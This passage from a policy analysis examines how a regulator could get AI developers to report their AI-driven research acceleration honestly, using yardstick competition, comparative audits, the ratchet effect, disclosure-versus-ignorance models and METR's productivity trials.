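A regulator could instead ask employees directly. If it interviewed all 50 researchers in confidence and their errors were independent, the average of their estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.07. But colleagues probably share some misconceptions about how much AI helps them. If half the variance in their errors were common to all of them, the standard deviation would be about 0.36, still better than the single auditor's 0.5. Interviewing everyone would also protect anyone who told the regulator the board's estimate, since the developer couldn't tell from the interviews who had done so.

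## Judging each developer's report against its rivals'

Auditors and employees supply evidence about one developer at a time. A regulator that receives reports from several developers can also compare them, possibly without asking anyone for more information.

### Leaving out the firm's own figure

Economists call the simplest version yardstick competition. A monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator then cuts its price to match. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed tying each firm's price to the costs of identical firms instead. A firm that cuts its costs then keeps the savings, because its own costs no longer affect its price.

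The same method works on reports. In the earlier shading model, a developer gained $100 million for each unit by which it lowered the regulator's estimate, and it shaded by 0.2. Suppose the regulator now bases each of four developers' obligations on the average of the other three reports. Shading still costs a developer money but no longer lightens its own obligation, so the developer has no reason to shade. If the regulator instead averages all four reports, each developer's own figure counts for a quarter, so each developer shades by 0.05. The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues suggested in March would work like this second rule if a government based a common obligation on them.

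Yardstick competition needs three conditions. The first is that the same forces, such as better chips or published research that everyone can use, drive every firm's figure. Otherwise the regulator can learn little about a firm from its rivals' average.

The second is that the regulator can correct for differences between firms. Shleifer extends the scheme to firms whose differences are observable, and compares it to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis. An AI regulator might similarly adjust for computing power, provided that developers can't manipulate the adjustment, as hospitals could by recording more serious diagnoses to raise their payments.

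The third condition is that the firms don't coordinate their reports.

AI developers pose a further problem because they compete with each other, whereas the firms in Shleifer's model serve separate markets. A developer that reports a higher factor raises its three rivals' obligations. If $100 million of extra costs for its rivals is worth $20 million to the developer, it will overstate its factor by 0.04. If those costs are worth the full $100 million to it, it will overstate by 0.2, as large as the original distortion but in the opposite direction.

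### What happened in the water industry

The British government privatised the water industry in England and Wales in 1989. Each company had a regional monopoly, so the regulator, Ofwat, compared companies' costs when it set their prices. After its 1999 review, average bills fell by about 12% in a year, partly because of these comparisons and partly because borrowing had become cheaper.

Ofwat needed enough companies to compare, so the law required the competition authorities to examine large water mergers and consider whether losing a company would worsen Ofwat's comparisons. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the water industry had in 1989.

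Comparing companies also didn't make all of them honest. In 2007 Ofwat proposed fining Southern Water £20.3 million for deliberately misreporting its customer service. Ofwat adjusted prices partly according to each company's own service scores, so a company could still gain by inflating its figures.

Other countries have used yardsticks for energy grids, railways and buses. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) reports that several schemes made firms more efficient or lowered prices, while others were less successful.

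### Using a rival's report as evidence

A regulator can also keep a developer's obligation tied to its own report and check that report against a rival's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that if people's private information is correlated, a principal can often get them to reveal all of it without letting them profit from having it.

Suppose two developers each have a 30% chance of having a factor of 2.5, as in the standard example, but their factors tend to match. The probability that one developer's factor is 2.5 is 1/7 if its rival's is 1.3 and 2/3 if its rival's is also 2.5. The regulator makes any developer that reports "low" accept a bet in which it receives $109 million if its rival also reports "low" and pays $655 million if its rival reports "high".

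If the rival is honest, a developer at 1.3 breaks even on average, because it wins six times out of seven. A developer at 2.5 that lies expects to lose $400 million, exactly what the obligation would cost it, so the regulator has deterred lying without an audit.

Limited liability weakens this result. If the regulator can collect at most $400 million, it must also shrink the prize so that honest slow developers still break even. A liar then expects to lose only $244 million, so it prefers lying to the obligation. Weaker correlation requires larger bets. If the chance of a fast rival is 2/7 for a slow developer and 1/3 for a fast one, the losing payment must be $6 billion. Honest slow developers would pay it two times out of seven, which might bankrupt them.

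The bet also depends on the rival's honesty. If both developers always report "low", neither bears the obligation and the regulator pays each of them $109 million.

### Auditing the lowest report

A regulator that can afford only a few audits could compare developers' reports to decide which developers to audit. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests two audit rules based on such comparisons, which make firms compete to appear more compliant than each other.

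Suppose four developers each have a true risk indicator of 2.0 but report 1.8. Each reported unit costs a developer $100 million in obligations. The regulator can audit one developer in each round of filings, and the audit always reveals the true value. A developer caught underreporting pays $300 million for each unit it hid.

If the regulator audits one developer at random, each expects to pay $75 million per hidden unit and save $100 million, so under-reporting is profitable. Suppose the regulator instead audits the developer with the lowest report, choosing at random only if there is a tie. If all four report 1.8, each has a one-in-four chance of paying $60 million, an expected penalty of $15 million. A developer that reports 1.81 instead adds $1 million to its obligation but avoids the audit. The other three have the same incentive, so the developers keep raising their reports until they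 are almost at 2.0. No developer gains by reporting less than the others, because the lowest is certain to be audited and would pay $300 million per hidden unit to save $100 million.

A less abrupt rule lowers the audit probability gradually as a developer's report rises relative to the others. Let b be the obligation per unit reported, f the penalty per unit hidden, p the audit probability, and g the fall in that probability for each extra unit reported. A developer then shades by the amount s that satisfies

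p·f + g·f·s = b.

The first term is the expected penalty the developer avoids on the extra unit it reports. The second is its gain from lowering the chance of an audit of everything it still hides. If reporting 0.1 more lowers the audit probability by ten percentage points, then g = 1 and each developer underreports by about 0.08. A steeper rule would reduce underreporting further.

*Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) tested such a rule with 131 participants, mostly students, in France. In each of seven rounds, participants in groups of three chose a level of polluting activity up to 100 and then reported it. They paid 2.5 for each unit they reported and 3 for each hidden unit that an audit found. One person in each group was audited.

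| Audit rule | Participants know others' activity? | Average true level | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 90 | 25 |
| Comparative | No | 88 | 68 |
| Random | Yes | 90 | 27 |
| Comparative | Yes | 84 | 56 |

The comparative rule made reports much more truthful with the same number of audits. People who cared only about money would have reported nothing under random audits, so some participants evidently disliked lying.

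*On optimal audit mechanisms for environmental taxes* (Oestreich, 2017) predicts that comparative audits can also bring actual pollution down to the efficient level if firms know what their rivals emit. In the experiment, the audits reduced pollution significantly, but only to 84, above the efficient level of 75.

The experiment avoided two difficulties that an AI regulator would face. All participants had the same costs and benefits, and nobody met the same group member twice.

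Differences between developers can defeat the rule. If one honest developer is at 1.3 and the other three are at 2.0, the regulator always audits the honest one, so the others can report 1.31 without any risk. The regulator would instead need to audit the developer whose report is furthest below the level predicted from its computing power and staff, which requires a good prediction.

### Agreeing to stay low

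The four developers in the example could also agree to keep reporting 1.8. Each would save $20 million per filing and expect to pay $15 million in penalties, leaving it $5 million better off than if everyone told the truth.

A developer that broke the agreement by reporting slightly more would escape the penalty and keep nearly $20 million, but only once. If the others then went back to honest reporting, it would lose $5 million in every later filing. The agreement therefore holds if each developer values a gain in the next filing at least 75% as much as the same gain today. Almost any solvent company would value it that highly if filings were quarterly.

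An agreement is even easier to maintain under the yardstick that leaves out each developer's own report. If all four shade by 0.2, each saves $20 million in obligations and spends $10 million on shading. A developer that goes back to reporting truthfully saves that $10 million and still benefits from its rivals' shading. The agreement holds if developers value next quarter's gains at least half as much as this quarter's, the same threshold that Dijkstra and colleagues derive for firms that agree not to cut costs.

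A cautious regulator might prefer to hold every developer to the highest factor that anyone reports. This would make it easier for developers to keep their reports low, because any developer that reported a higher factor would raise its own obligation. Dijkstra and colleagues studied the equivalent rule for prices, which ties every firm's price to the costs of the most efficient firm. In their laboratory experiment, this rule led to higher prices than the other three yardsticks they tested.

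The evidence on the other yardsticks is less clear. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, *Collusion under yardstick competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) found that leaving a firm's own costs out of its yardstick encouraged so much collusion among equal-sized firms that an average including every firm worked better. An earlier version with the same title proposed that firms are more tempted to collude when competition leaves them little profit. Dijkstra and colleagues used firms of various sizes and found that leaving out the firm's own costs gave the lowest prices overall, despite the collusion.

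Their earlier work also found less collusion when firms differed more. AI developers differ a great deal, so they may find it hard to agree to distort their reports in the same way. But these differences also make their reports harder to compare.

Payments between firms can help unequal partners agree. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, models firms that must make their agreement before they learn their private information and can't communicate afterwards. In this model, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, and AI developers could conceal payments in contracts of that kind.

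Confidential filings would make it harder for developers to enforce an agreement to report low figures, because they couldn't see who had broken it. They could avoid this problem by agreeing on a measurement method that gives everyone a low figure. Each developer could then apply the method honestly, and an auditor who checked the calculations would find nothing wrong. A regulator should therefore be careful about letting the industry write the common definition of a risk indicator.

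### The figures that AI developers publish

For now, developers publish figures that nobody could use as a yardstick.

| Developer | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 50%, early 2026 | Share of the company's new code that AI generates |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Share of approved code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
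| OpenAI | "Research intern" achieved, September 2026 | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| OpenAI | 3.1 workdays | Amount of work that the company hands to AI agents |

The Google figure comes from its parent company, Alphabet, as cited by Chan and colleagues. It may not be comparable to Anthropic's 80%, because Google also writes code for Search, Android and many other products, so a large share of its code might have little to do with AI research. The two figures also come from different months, in a year when AI use was growing quickly.

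The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of research speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If reviewers can't keep up, the share could rise further while research hardly speeds up.

OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had reached the intern goal, but that claim is about what a system can do, not how much of OpenAI's research it does. The 3.1 workdays figure concerns actual use, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A regulator can't tell from either claim whether OpenAI has automated more or less than the 26% that Anthropic reports.

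### What a common definition could fix

A regulator could ask every developer for the share of its AI research tasks that AI completed without human help. It would have to weight tasks by how long they used to take, fix the reporting period, and have the same independent reviewers judge a sample from each company, so that the answers at least measured the same thing. The regulator could then ask why two developers with similar staff and computing power reported 20% and 60%, or why one developer's share stayed flat while its rivals' doubled.

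If every developer slanted its figures equally, comparing them still couldn't reveal it. The comparison also couldn't establish what any one developer's figure should be, because each developer measures only its own research, whereas banks that lend to the same borrower all assess that borrower.

This matters most for the fastest developer. Suppose three developers are truly at 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, and a fourth is at 2.5. Under the yardstick, the fourth developer's obligation depends on its rivals' average of 1.7. At $100 million per unit, that obligation is $80 million too low. If the obligation depends instead on the developer's own report, and the regulator audits the lowest report, the fourth developer can report 1.75 and save $75 million without being audited.

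If the developer honestly reports 2.5, it looks like an outlier. It may really be faster, but the regulator would see the same figure if the developer had measured badly or exaggerated to burden its rivals. Only the developer's own records could help the regulator tell these explanations apart. A water regulator can often treat an unusually high cost as a sign of inefficiency and hold the company to the average, but an AI regulator that adjusted unusual reports towards the average would lose the warning it most needs.

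## Repeated reporting when candour leads to stricter rules

The calculations so far treat each filing as if it were the only one. In practice, developers would file every quarter or year, and a regulator could use this year's report to set next year's obligations. A developer that expects this has another reason to look slow now.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the classic case, the Soviet factory. If a factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised the target for later years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) treats the manager's problem as a trade-off between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later.

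### Two years of the standard example

Suppose a "high" report brings the $400 million obligation this year and again next year, and the developer values next year's dollar at 90 cents. Telling the truth then costs a developer at 2.5

$400 million + 0.9 × $400 million = $760 million,

which is also what an undetected lie saves. If an audit exposes the lie, the regulator restores both years' obligations and adds the $1,600 million penalty, for a total of $2,360 million. With perfect audits, the regulator has to audit 760/2,360, or about 32%, of "low" reports, compared with 20% when only one year is at stake. If the obligation lasted five years, it would have to audit 51%. Weak audits also fail sooner. When audits catch fewer than 32% of lies, no audit rate protects the two-year obligation.

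This assumes that the developer stays at 2.5, that it can pay the whole bill, and that the penalty doesn't grow with how long the lie lasts. The most important assumption is that the regulator uses the first report for both years. If the developer had to file again in the second year and faced the same 20% chance of an audit, the first lie would save it only the first year's $400 million, and that chance would be enough to deter lying in each year.

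The problem returns if the regulator is tougher on developers it already knows to be fast. Suppose those developers face an $800 million obligation in the second year, while a developer reporting "high" for the first time faces $400 million. A developer at 2.5 can report "low" in the first year and "high" in the second, claiming its research has only just sped up. If nobody catches it, the developer saves $760 million, so the regulator again has to audit 32% of the first year's "low" reports.

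### A promise to ignore what the firm has said

The regulator could remove this extra incentive by promising not to use the first report when it sets the second year's terms. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, model a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the firm's costs but not how efficient the firm is. If the regulator can commit to both periods' terms in advance, it does best to offer the same contract twice and ignore what it learned from the first period.

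But once a developer has truthfully reported 2.5, the regulator has an incentive to break its promise, because stricter security would prevent harm and breaking its word can't change a report it already holds. Even a regulator that means to keep the promise may be replaced before it can, and Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration can't bind the next. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, describe the same problem in central planning, where planners usually revise their schemes without having committed to a method of revision.

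Without commitment, Laffont and Tirole find that no first-period contract gets firms to fully reveal their efficiency when it can take any value in a range. The earlier shading model helps explain why. In that model, as with the scoring rules, a small enough lie is always profitable. For example, if next year's obligation rises by $100 million per unit of the reported factor, a developer at 2.5 that spends $25,000 to distort its records by 0.01 saves $900,000 in today's money.

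In that model, every developer shaded its report by the same amount, so the regulator could add that amount back. The regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model can't do this, because a firm may quit before the second period.

### Slow developers that claim to be fast

To see why quitting matters, suppose the regulator has no usable audits and instead tries to buy candour by paying $760 million in the first year to any developer that reports "high". This payment exactly covers two years of obligations, so a developer at 2.5 loses nothing by telling the truth.

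But a developer at 1.3 can also report "high". It takes the $760 million, meets the first year's $400 million obligation and avoids the second year's, which puts it $360 million ahead. It could avoid the second obligation by moving its research abroad, or simply by proving in the second year that its factor is 1.3. So slow developers now misreport too, in the opposite direction.

*A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) describes what economists call a "take the money and run" strategy, in which a seller with high costs trades large volumes at high prices early on and then breaches the contract.

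The regulator could instead pay $400 million in each year, so that a slow developer would gain nothing by staying for only one. But after a fast developer had revealed itself, the regulator would have no reason to make the second payment, and a developer that foresaw this would report "low". Governments are unlikely to make such payments, but they might well offer quicker approvals or public contracts to developers that report frankly. If those benefits came before the duties, a slow developer could still take them and leave.

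### Evidence from a laboratory and from Chile

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) tested the idea with 159 participants in France. Participants played either firms or talented workers, and a computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of all workers. A firm couldn't see a worker's talent. It charged every worker a low fee in the first stage, saw how much the worker produced, and then chose a low or high fee for a second stage that counted double.

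A talented worker who produced a lot in the first stage earned 35 points, but could then expect the firm to charge the high fee, which left only 34 more. One who held back earned 22.5 points, plus 70 more if the firm was fooled into charging the low fee. Talented workers held back in 171 of 280 cases, or 61%. When the same people played the first stage alone, with no later fee, they held back about 4% of the time. Firms did charge the high fee after 92% of high outputs, compared with only 12% of low ones.

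The result comes from just 14 talented workers, four of whom never hid their ability. According to Charness and colleagues, an earlier experiment from 1998 found little ratcheting, while one from 1999, which used Chinese factory managers as well as students, found it once players had learned how the game worked.

Talented workers almost stopped hiding their ability when Charness and colleagues let the two sides change partners. They produced the high output every time when each worker could choose between two firms, and 88% of the time when each firm could choose between two workers, because a worker who may not be rehired has little to gain from holding back. AI developers are closer to the version without competition, because they can't easily change regulators and will face the same one next year.

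There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied Chilean electricity distributors under price caps, which limit what a company may charge until the next review. Reported costs fell relative to revenue after the caps began. But from 1989, the strong reductions at the start of each period reversed every four years, when the regulator carried out its reviews. Di Tella and Dyck suggest strategic behaviour as a possible explanation. A company that expects low costs to lead to a lower cap would want its costs to appear high at review time, although the timing alone can't show whether it padded its figures or really spent more.

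The evidence from farming is weaker, as a 1999 study of American farm leases cited by Charness and colleagues found only limited signs of ratcheting. Case studies are more vivid but less systematic. For example, Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so that they wouldn't look too productive.

### Fixing the terms for several years

With a price cap, the regulator tries to commit to letting a company keep whatever it saves between reviews. The company then has no reason to hide its savings until the next review approaches. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes the resulting cycle, in which the company persuades the regulator that its costs are high, cuts them, profits for a few years, and then claims high costs again at renewal.

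Long terms are also dangerous when the thing being regulated changes quickly. Suppose a regulator sets each developer's obligation for four years based on its first report, and a developer at 1.3 has a 25% chance each year of moving to 2.5. On average, it will spend about 1.3 years of the four at 2.5 without any obligation. If the obligation would have prevented $1 billion of harm a year, as in the earlier example, the long term allows about $1.3 billion of preventable harm and saves about $0.5 billion in compliance costs. A regulator that had fixed Anthropic's terms in February 2026, when Claude "led" under 1% of the company's research, would have been relying on an outdated figure by August, when the share was 26%.

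It would be better to fix the rule and let each developer's obligation change with its current indicator. The regulator could promise that in each of the next five years, any developer at 2.5 will bear the $400 million obligation for that year, whatever it reported before. A developer whose research speeds up then comes under the obligation at its next filing, and past candour doesn't increase anyone's obligation. However, the regulator can't respond if it discovers that a $400 million obligation is too weak. It could reserve the right to reopen the rule early after a serious accident or a jump in independent test scores, but not because of anything a developer reports about itself.

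The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) summarises Tirole's work as advising governments that can't make long-term commitments to use weaker incentives and learn gradually. In the two-year example, halving the obligation to $200 million a year lowers the required audit rate back to 19%. A floor that ties half of the full $400 million to an outside measure, such as computing power, gives the same rate but again disadvantages slow developers.

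### Lighter inspection for a good record

A regulator can also use firms' past compliance to decide whom to audit. Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that regulators limited to small fines should sort firms into two groups, inspecting the first rarely and the second often. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group and can return only by passing inspections. The threat of being moved can make firms comply at least some of the time, even when no single fine would.

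Suppose a developer caught lying loses its good standing for five years, and the extra filings and resident inspectors cost it $200 million a year. The present value of those costs is about $737 million. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and perfect audits, the regulator would have to audit 35% of "low" reports, compared with 99.8% if the developer faced no loss of standing.

The record must measure whether a developer reports honestly. If a developer loses its good standing for reporting a high factor, rather than for lying about it, the rule recreates the ratchet. A clean record can also mislead, because a developer with a factor of 1.3 has no reason to lie and so passes every audit. If its factor later rises to 2.5, it will have a reason to lie for the first time, while its clean record means that the regulator audits it least.

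*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) opens with a cautionary example. The US aviation regulator increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people.

Their model uses repetition differently, for a regulator that can't commit to audits. A firm can fall out of compliance at random, but taking care makes this less likely. While the firm reports that it complies, the regulator inspects at fixed, predictable intervals. If the firm admits a breach, it pays an immediate charge and then a steady fine, and inspections stop until it complies again. The immediate charge is lowest just after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches, so the firm gains nothing by waiting to confess.

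In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, a regulator that can't commit to random inspections uses scheduled ones, even though these seem easier to game. Random inspections would cost less with commitment, but the firm can't tell whether one has been skipped. It notices at once if a scheduled inspection doesn't happen, and then it stops taking care. To avoid this, the regulator keeps to the timetable, and the firm reports honestly throughout.

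This works only if a breach lasts long enough for the next inspection to find it. As compliance becomes more changeable, the interval between inspections shrinks towards zero. The method may suit a high acceleration factor fairly well, since a developer with a factor of 2.5 in March will probably still have a high one in June. But inspections could easily miss a week in which nobody reviewed the AI's code.

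### Baselines that move

Some indicators compare the current pace of a developer's research with its past pace, so past reports affect later ones even if the obligation never changes. Suppose a developer's research gets 50% faster every year.

| Year | Pace | Factor against year 0 | Factor against the previous year | Factor if the baseline moves to year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | – |
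| 1 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

If an obligation applies at a factor of 2, a fixed baseline triggers it from year 2 onwards. A baseline that always uses the previous year never triggers it, even though research ends up five times as fast. With the reset, the obligation stops applying in year 3, when the developer's research reaches a record speed.

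With a fixed baseline, the developer wants its base year to look fast, which is the opposite of the Soviet manager's motive. In year 2 it could get below the threshold by raising the year 0 figure from 10 to 11.3. Anthropic's doubling threshold could be raised in a similar way, since it depends partly on the fastest progress the company has observed without significant help from AI. If progress ran at 14 points a year before AI helped much and at 18 afterwards, the threshold would be 28, or 36 if the company counted the later period as unaided.

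One advantage of a previous-year baseline is that a developer that understates its pace once tends to lose the savings the next year. Suppose the obligation costs $100 million per unit of the factor. Understating this year's pace by 10% saves $15 million now, but raises next year's factor from 1.5 to 1.67, which costs $15 million in today's money. The developer can avoid that cost by understating its pace by 10% every year. Its later reports then give the correct growth rate, but the regulator never learns the true pace.

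Baselines become outdated, because research in 2030 may have little in common with research in 2024. Statistical offices handle the same problem in price indexes by linking the old series to the new one. At the reset in year 2, the regulator would record that research was already running at 2.25 times its original pace, and multiply each later figure by 2.25. The figure for year 3 would then be 3.4 again instead of 1.5. The regulator should audit the reset year with extra care, because understating the link as 2.0 instead of 2.25 would lower every later figure by 11%.

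## Firms that choose not to measure their own acceleration

All the rules so far assume that the developer knows its own acceleration factor. A developer that has never measured it can truthfully answer that it doesn't know, and an auditor would find nothing false in the filing. The developer may therefore choose not to measure it if reporting a high figure brings obligations that reporting no figure would avoid.

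Economists have studied this problem mainly in companies that sell risky products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will do. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad news can keep quiet, and customers can't tell it apart from a firm that never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, bad news reduces sales, so fewer firms pay to find out. Mandatory disclosure therefore gives the public everything firms know but leads firms to learn less. Either rule can be better overall.

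*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), shows that a seller will decline to test its product only if disclosure is mandatory. Under a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested. Without the duty, they might suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes the result to remove that suspicion.

Some models support mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, and that it is desirable to require them to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate. AI developers are surely in that position, since their managers see every day how much work AI does.

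### Three ways to avoid a damaging figure

The simplest way for a developer to avoid reporting its own acceleration is not to measure it. It can also measure badly on purpose, for example by choosing a test that is unlikely to detect a speedup, or measure properly and keep no record.

A developer that doesn't measure its own acceleration, or measures it badly, can still file a true report, so a penalty for false reports doesn't apply to it. If it did measure but kept no record, its managers know the result, and reporting "not measured" is a lie that is harder to prove. If auditors can't find the board's own estimate, they may detect too few lies to deter lying, however many audits the regulator carries out.

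A regulator could require developers to keep a record of every estimate of research speed that they give to their boards, and have an executive certify that the record is complete. It can also question people. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony under oath.

### What ignorance is worth

Suppose the developer in the standard example doesn't yet know whether its factor is 1.3 or 2.5. Measuring costs $5 million, and audits are good enough that it would report the result honestly. If it measures, it has a 30% chance of facing the $400 million obligation, an expected cost of $120 million. The total expected cost of measuring is therefore $125 million, while reporting "not measured" costs nothing.

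Let m be the cost of measuring, π the probability that the factor is high, and U the cost of whatever obligation the regulator attaches to "not measured". The developer measures only if

U ≥ m + πD,

which here means at least $125 million.

The developer may also want the figure for its own decisions, such as whether to hire researchers or buy chips. If the figure is worth $50 million to it for those purposes, it would measure without any reporting rule. Under the rule, it would stop measuring unless reporting "not measured" cost it at least $75 million. A badly designed duty to report can therefore leave both the developer and the regulator knowing less than before.

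Better audits make this worse, because a developer that could safely lie would have nothing to fear from measuring.

The $125 million figure also depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be fast. A developer that puts the chance at 80% expects an obligation of $320 million, so it will measure only if not measuring costs it at least $325 million. If the regulator charges every developer $125 million for not measuring, the ones that still don't measure will be those that think they are probably fast.

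### Making developers find out

A presumption of high risk solves that problem. The regulator treats any developer that hasn't measured as if its factor were 2.5, so U is $400 million. A developer will then measure unless it is almost 99% sure that it is fast, and a developer that sure very probably deserves the obligation anyway. The regulator doesn't have to guess what developers suspect or impose a large fine.

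But the presumption is harsh on developers that genuinely can't measure. If 70% of them are slow, it imposes an average cost of $280 million per filing on developers that needed no obligation.

The presumption also encourages bad tests. Suppose a developer picks a $5 million test that detects an acceleration factor of 2.5 only 20% of the time and never mistakes a slow developer for a fast one. If the developer is fast, choosing this test cuts its expected obligation from $120 million to $24 million. Yet a "low" result reduces the chance that the developer is fast only from 30% to about 26%. The regulator therefore has to specify how good a test must be to lift the presumption.

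Alternatively, a law could require developers to run named tests. The regulator would not need an audit to notice a missing result, but the fine would still have to be at least $125 million to deter developers from skipping them. Under California's $1 million maximum, a developer would be $124 million better off skipping the tests.

The tests that regulations specify also tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. They add that mandatory disclosure wouldn't discourage firms from learning about risks if a government could regulate testing perfectly.

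The regulator could instead commission the measurements and pay for them with a levy on developers, as it could for audits. Developers could then no longer choose not to measure or pick a weak test. They would also share the cost of inventing better methods, which no developer has much reason to fund alone if its rivals can copy them.

Public testing can be slow, however. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that the US National Toxicology Program took six to eight years to study one substance. An acceleration factor would be out of date by then. Firms may also dispute the results. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* summarises a later article in which Wagner argues that companies with a lot at stake invest in discrediting public research on the harm they may cause.

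### Untested chemicals

Chemicals provide the best-documented case of firms that didn't find out whether their products were toxic. Wagner cites a 1984 National Research Council study, which estimated that no toxicity data existed for about 80% of 48,523 unregulated industrial chemicals on the American market. The figure was lower for products that generally needed testing and approval before sale, at 38% for pesticides and their ingredients and 25% for drugs and their ingredients.

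Some of that gap would probably exist without the law, since a drug company has its own reasons to learn what a pill does to people. But companies' own need for the information can't alone explain the gap, because they had tested chemicals made in quantities above a million pounds a year no more often than those made in smaller quantities.

Wagner blames the courts as well as the market. Someone who sues over a cancer that appears decades after exposure has to prove that the product caused it, which takes research that usually only the manufacturer could have done. A manufacturer that does no research is therefore fairly safe from liability, while one that finds a risk has supplied evidence against itself. American courts do recognise a duty to test, but a victim who can't prove causation still loses, even if the reason is that the manufacturer didn't test.

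Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, a duty to disclose no longer discourages them from investigating. This hopeful result depends on victims being able to trace the harm, and it would be hard to trace a particular accident to the speed of a developer's research. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should also make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

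The chemical evidence also shows that a duty to test doesn't guarantee good tests. Of 170 tests on industrial chemicals that the council reviewed, 57 were so poor that they needed repeating.

People avoid inconvenient facts even when no law gives them a reason to. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave $5. When they could see both amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's payment was hidden but participants could reveal it for free, and 44% didn't look. Among participants in that version whose payoffs were the same as in the first, fewer than 40% split the money equally. A 2023 review of such experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 people, found that 40% avoided the information. The sums were small and the participants weren't running companies,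 so the percentages don't carry over to AI developers. But managers may avoid a troubling figure even without a $120 million incentive.

### What happened when METR tried to measure it

A firm may also leave the form blank innocently, because acceleration is very hard to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

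The participants thought they were working at an acceleration factor of 1.25, but the actual factor was about 0.84. A company that filed its staff's sincere opinion would have reported a speedup when they had slowed down. According to Fortune, the result also surprised the researchers.

That trial tested early-2025 tools, and its result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 people, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning participants and 4% for the new ones, or speedup factors of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no speedup. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, largely because people no longer wanted to work without AI.

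Some software developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

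Letting programmers choose which tasks to submit can hide a large speedup. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take ten hours with or without AI, and the other half take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. For one task of each kind, AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, a speedup of 2.5 times. If the programmer submits only the first kind, the trial finds no speedup. METR's participants weren't trying to hide anything, but an AI developer that wanted a low figure could copy the design, let its staff choose the tasks, and report the result truthfully.

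METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer models cause "material acceleration". The full update is more cautious. In it, METR thinks AI likely speeds people up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

### The methods that remain

METR is considering several other designs, and Chan and colleagues assess how practical some similar ones would be inside AI companies.

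| Method | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials | Higher pay and closer supervision | Covers a small part of real work |
| Trials that give each person AI for everything or nothing | More participants | Keen AI users are even less willing to join |
| Trials with fixed tasks | Expert participants and standard tasks | The tasks may not resemble real research |
| Staff surveys | A regular questionnaire | People misjudge their own speed |
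| Automated analysis of AI agents' transcripts | Access to work records | Someone must estimate how long the work would take without AI |
| Time-tracking software | New software and staff consent | Hours spent don't measure output |
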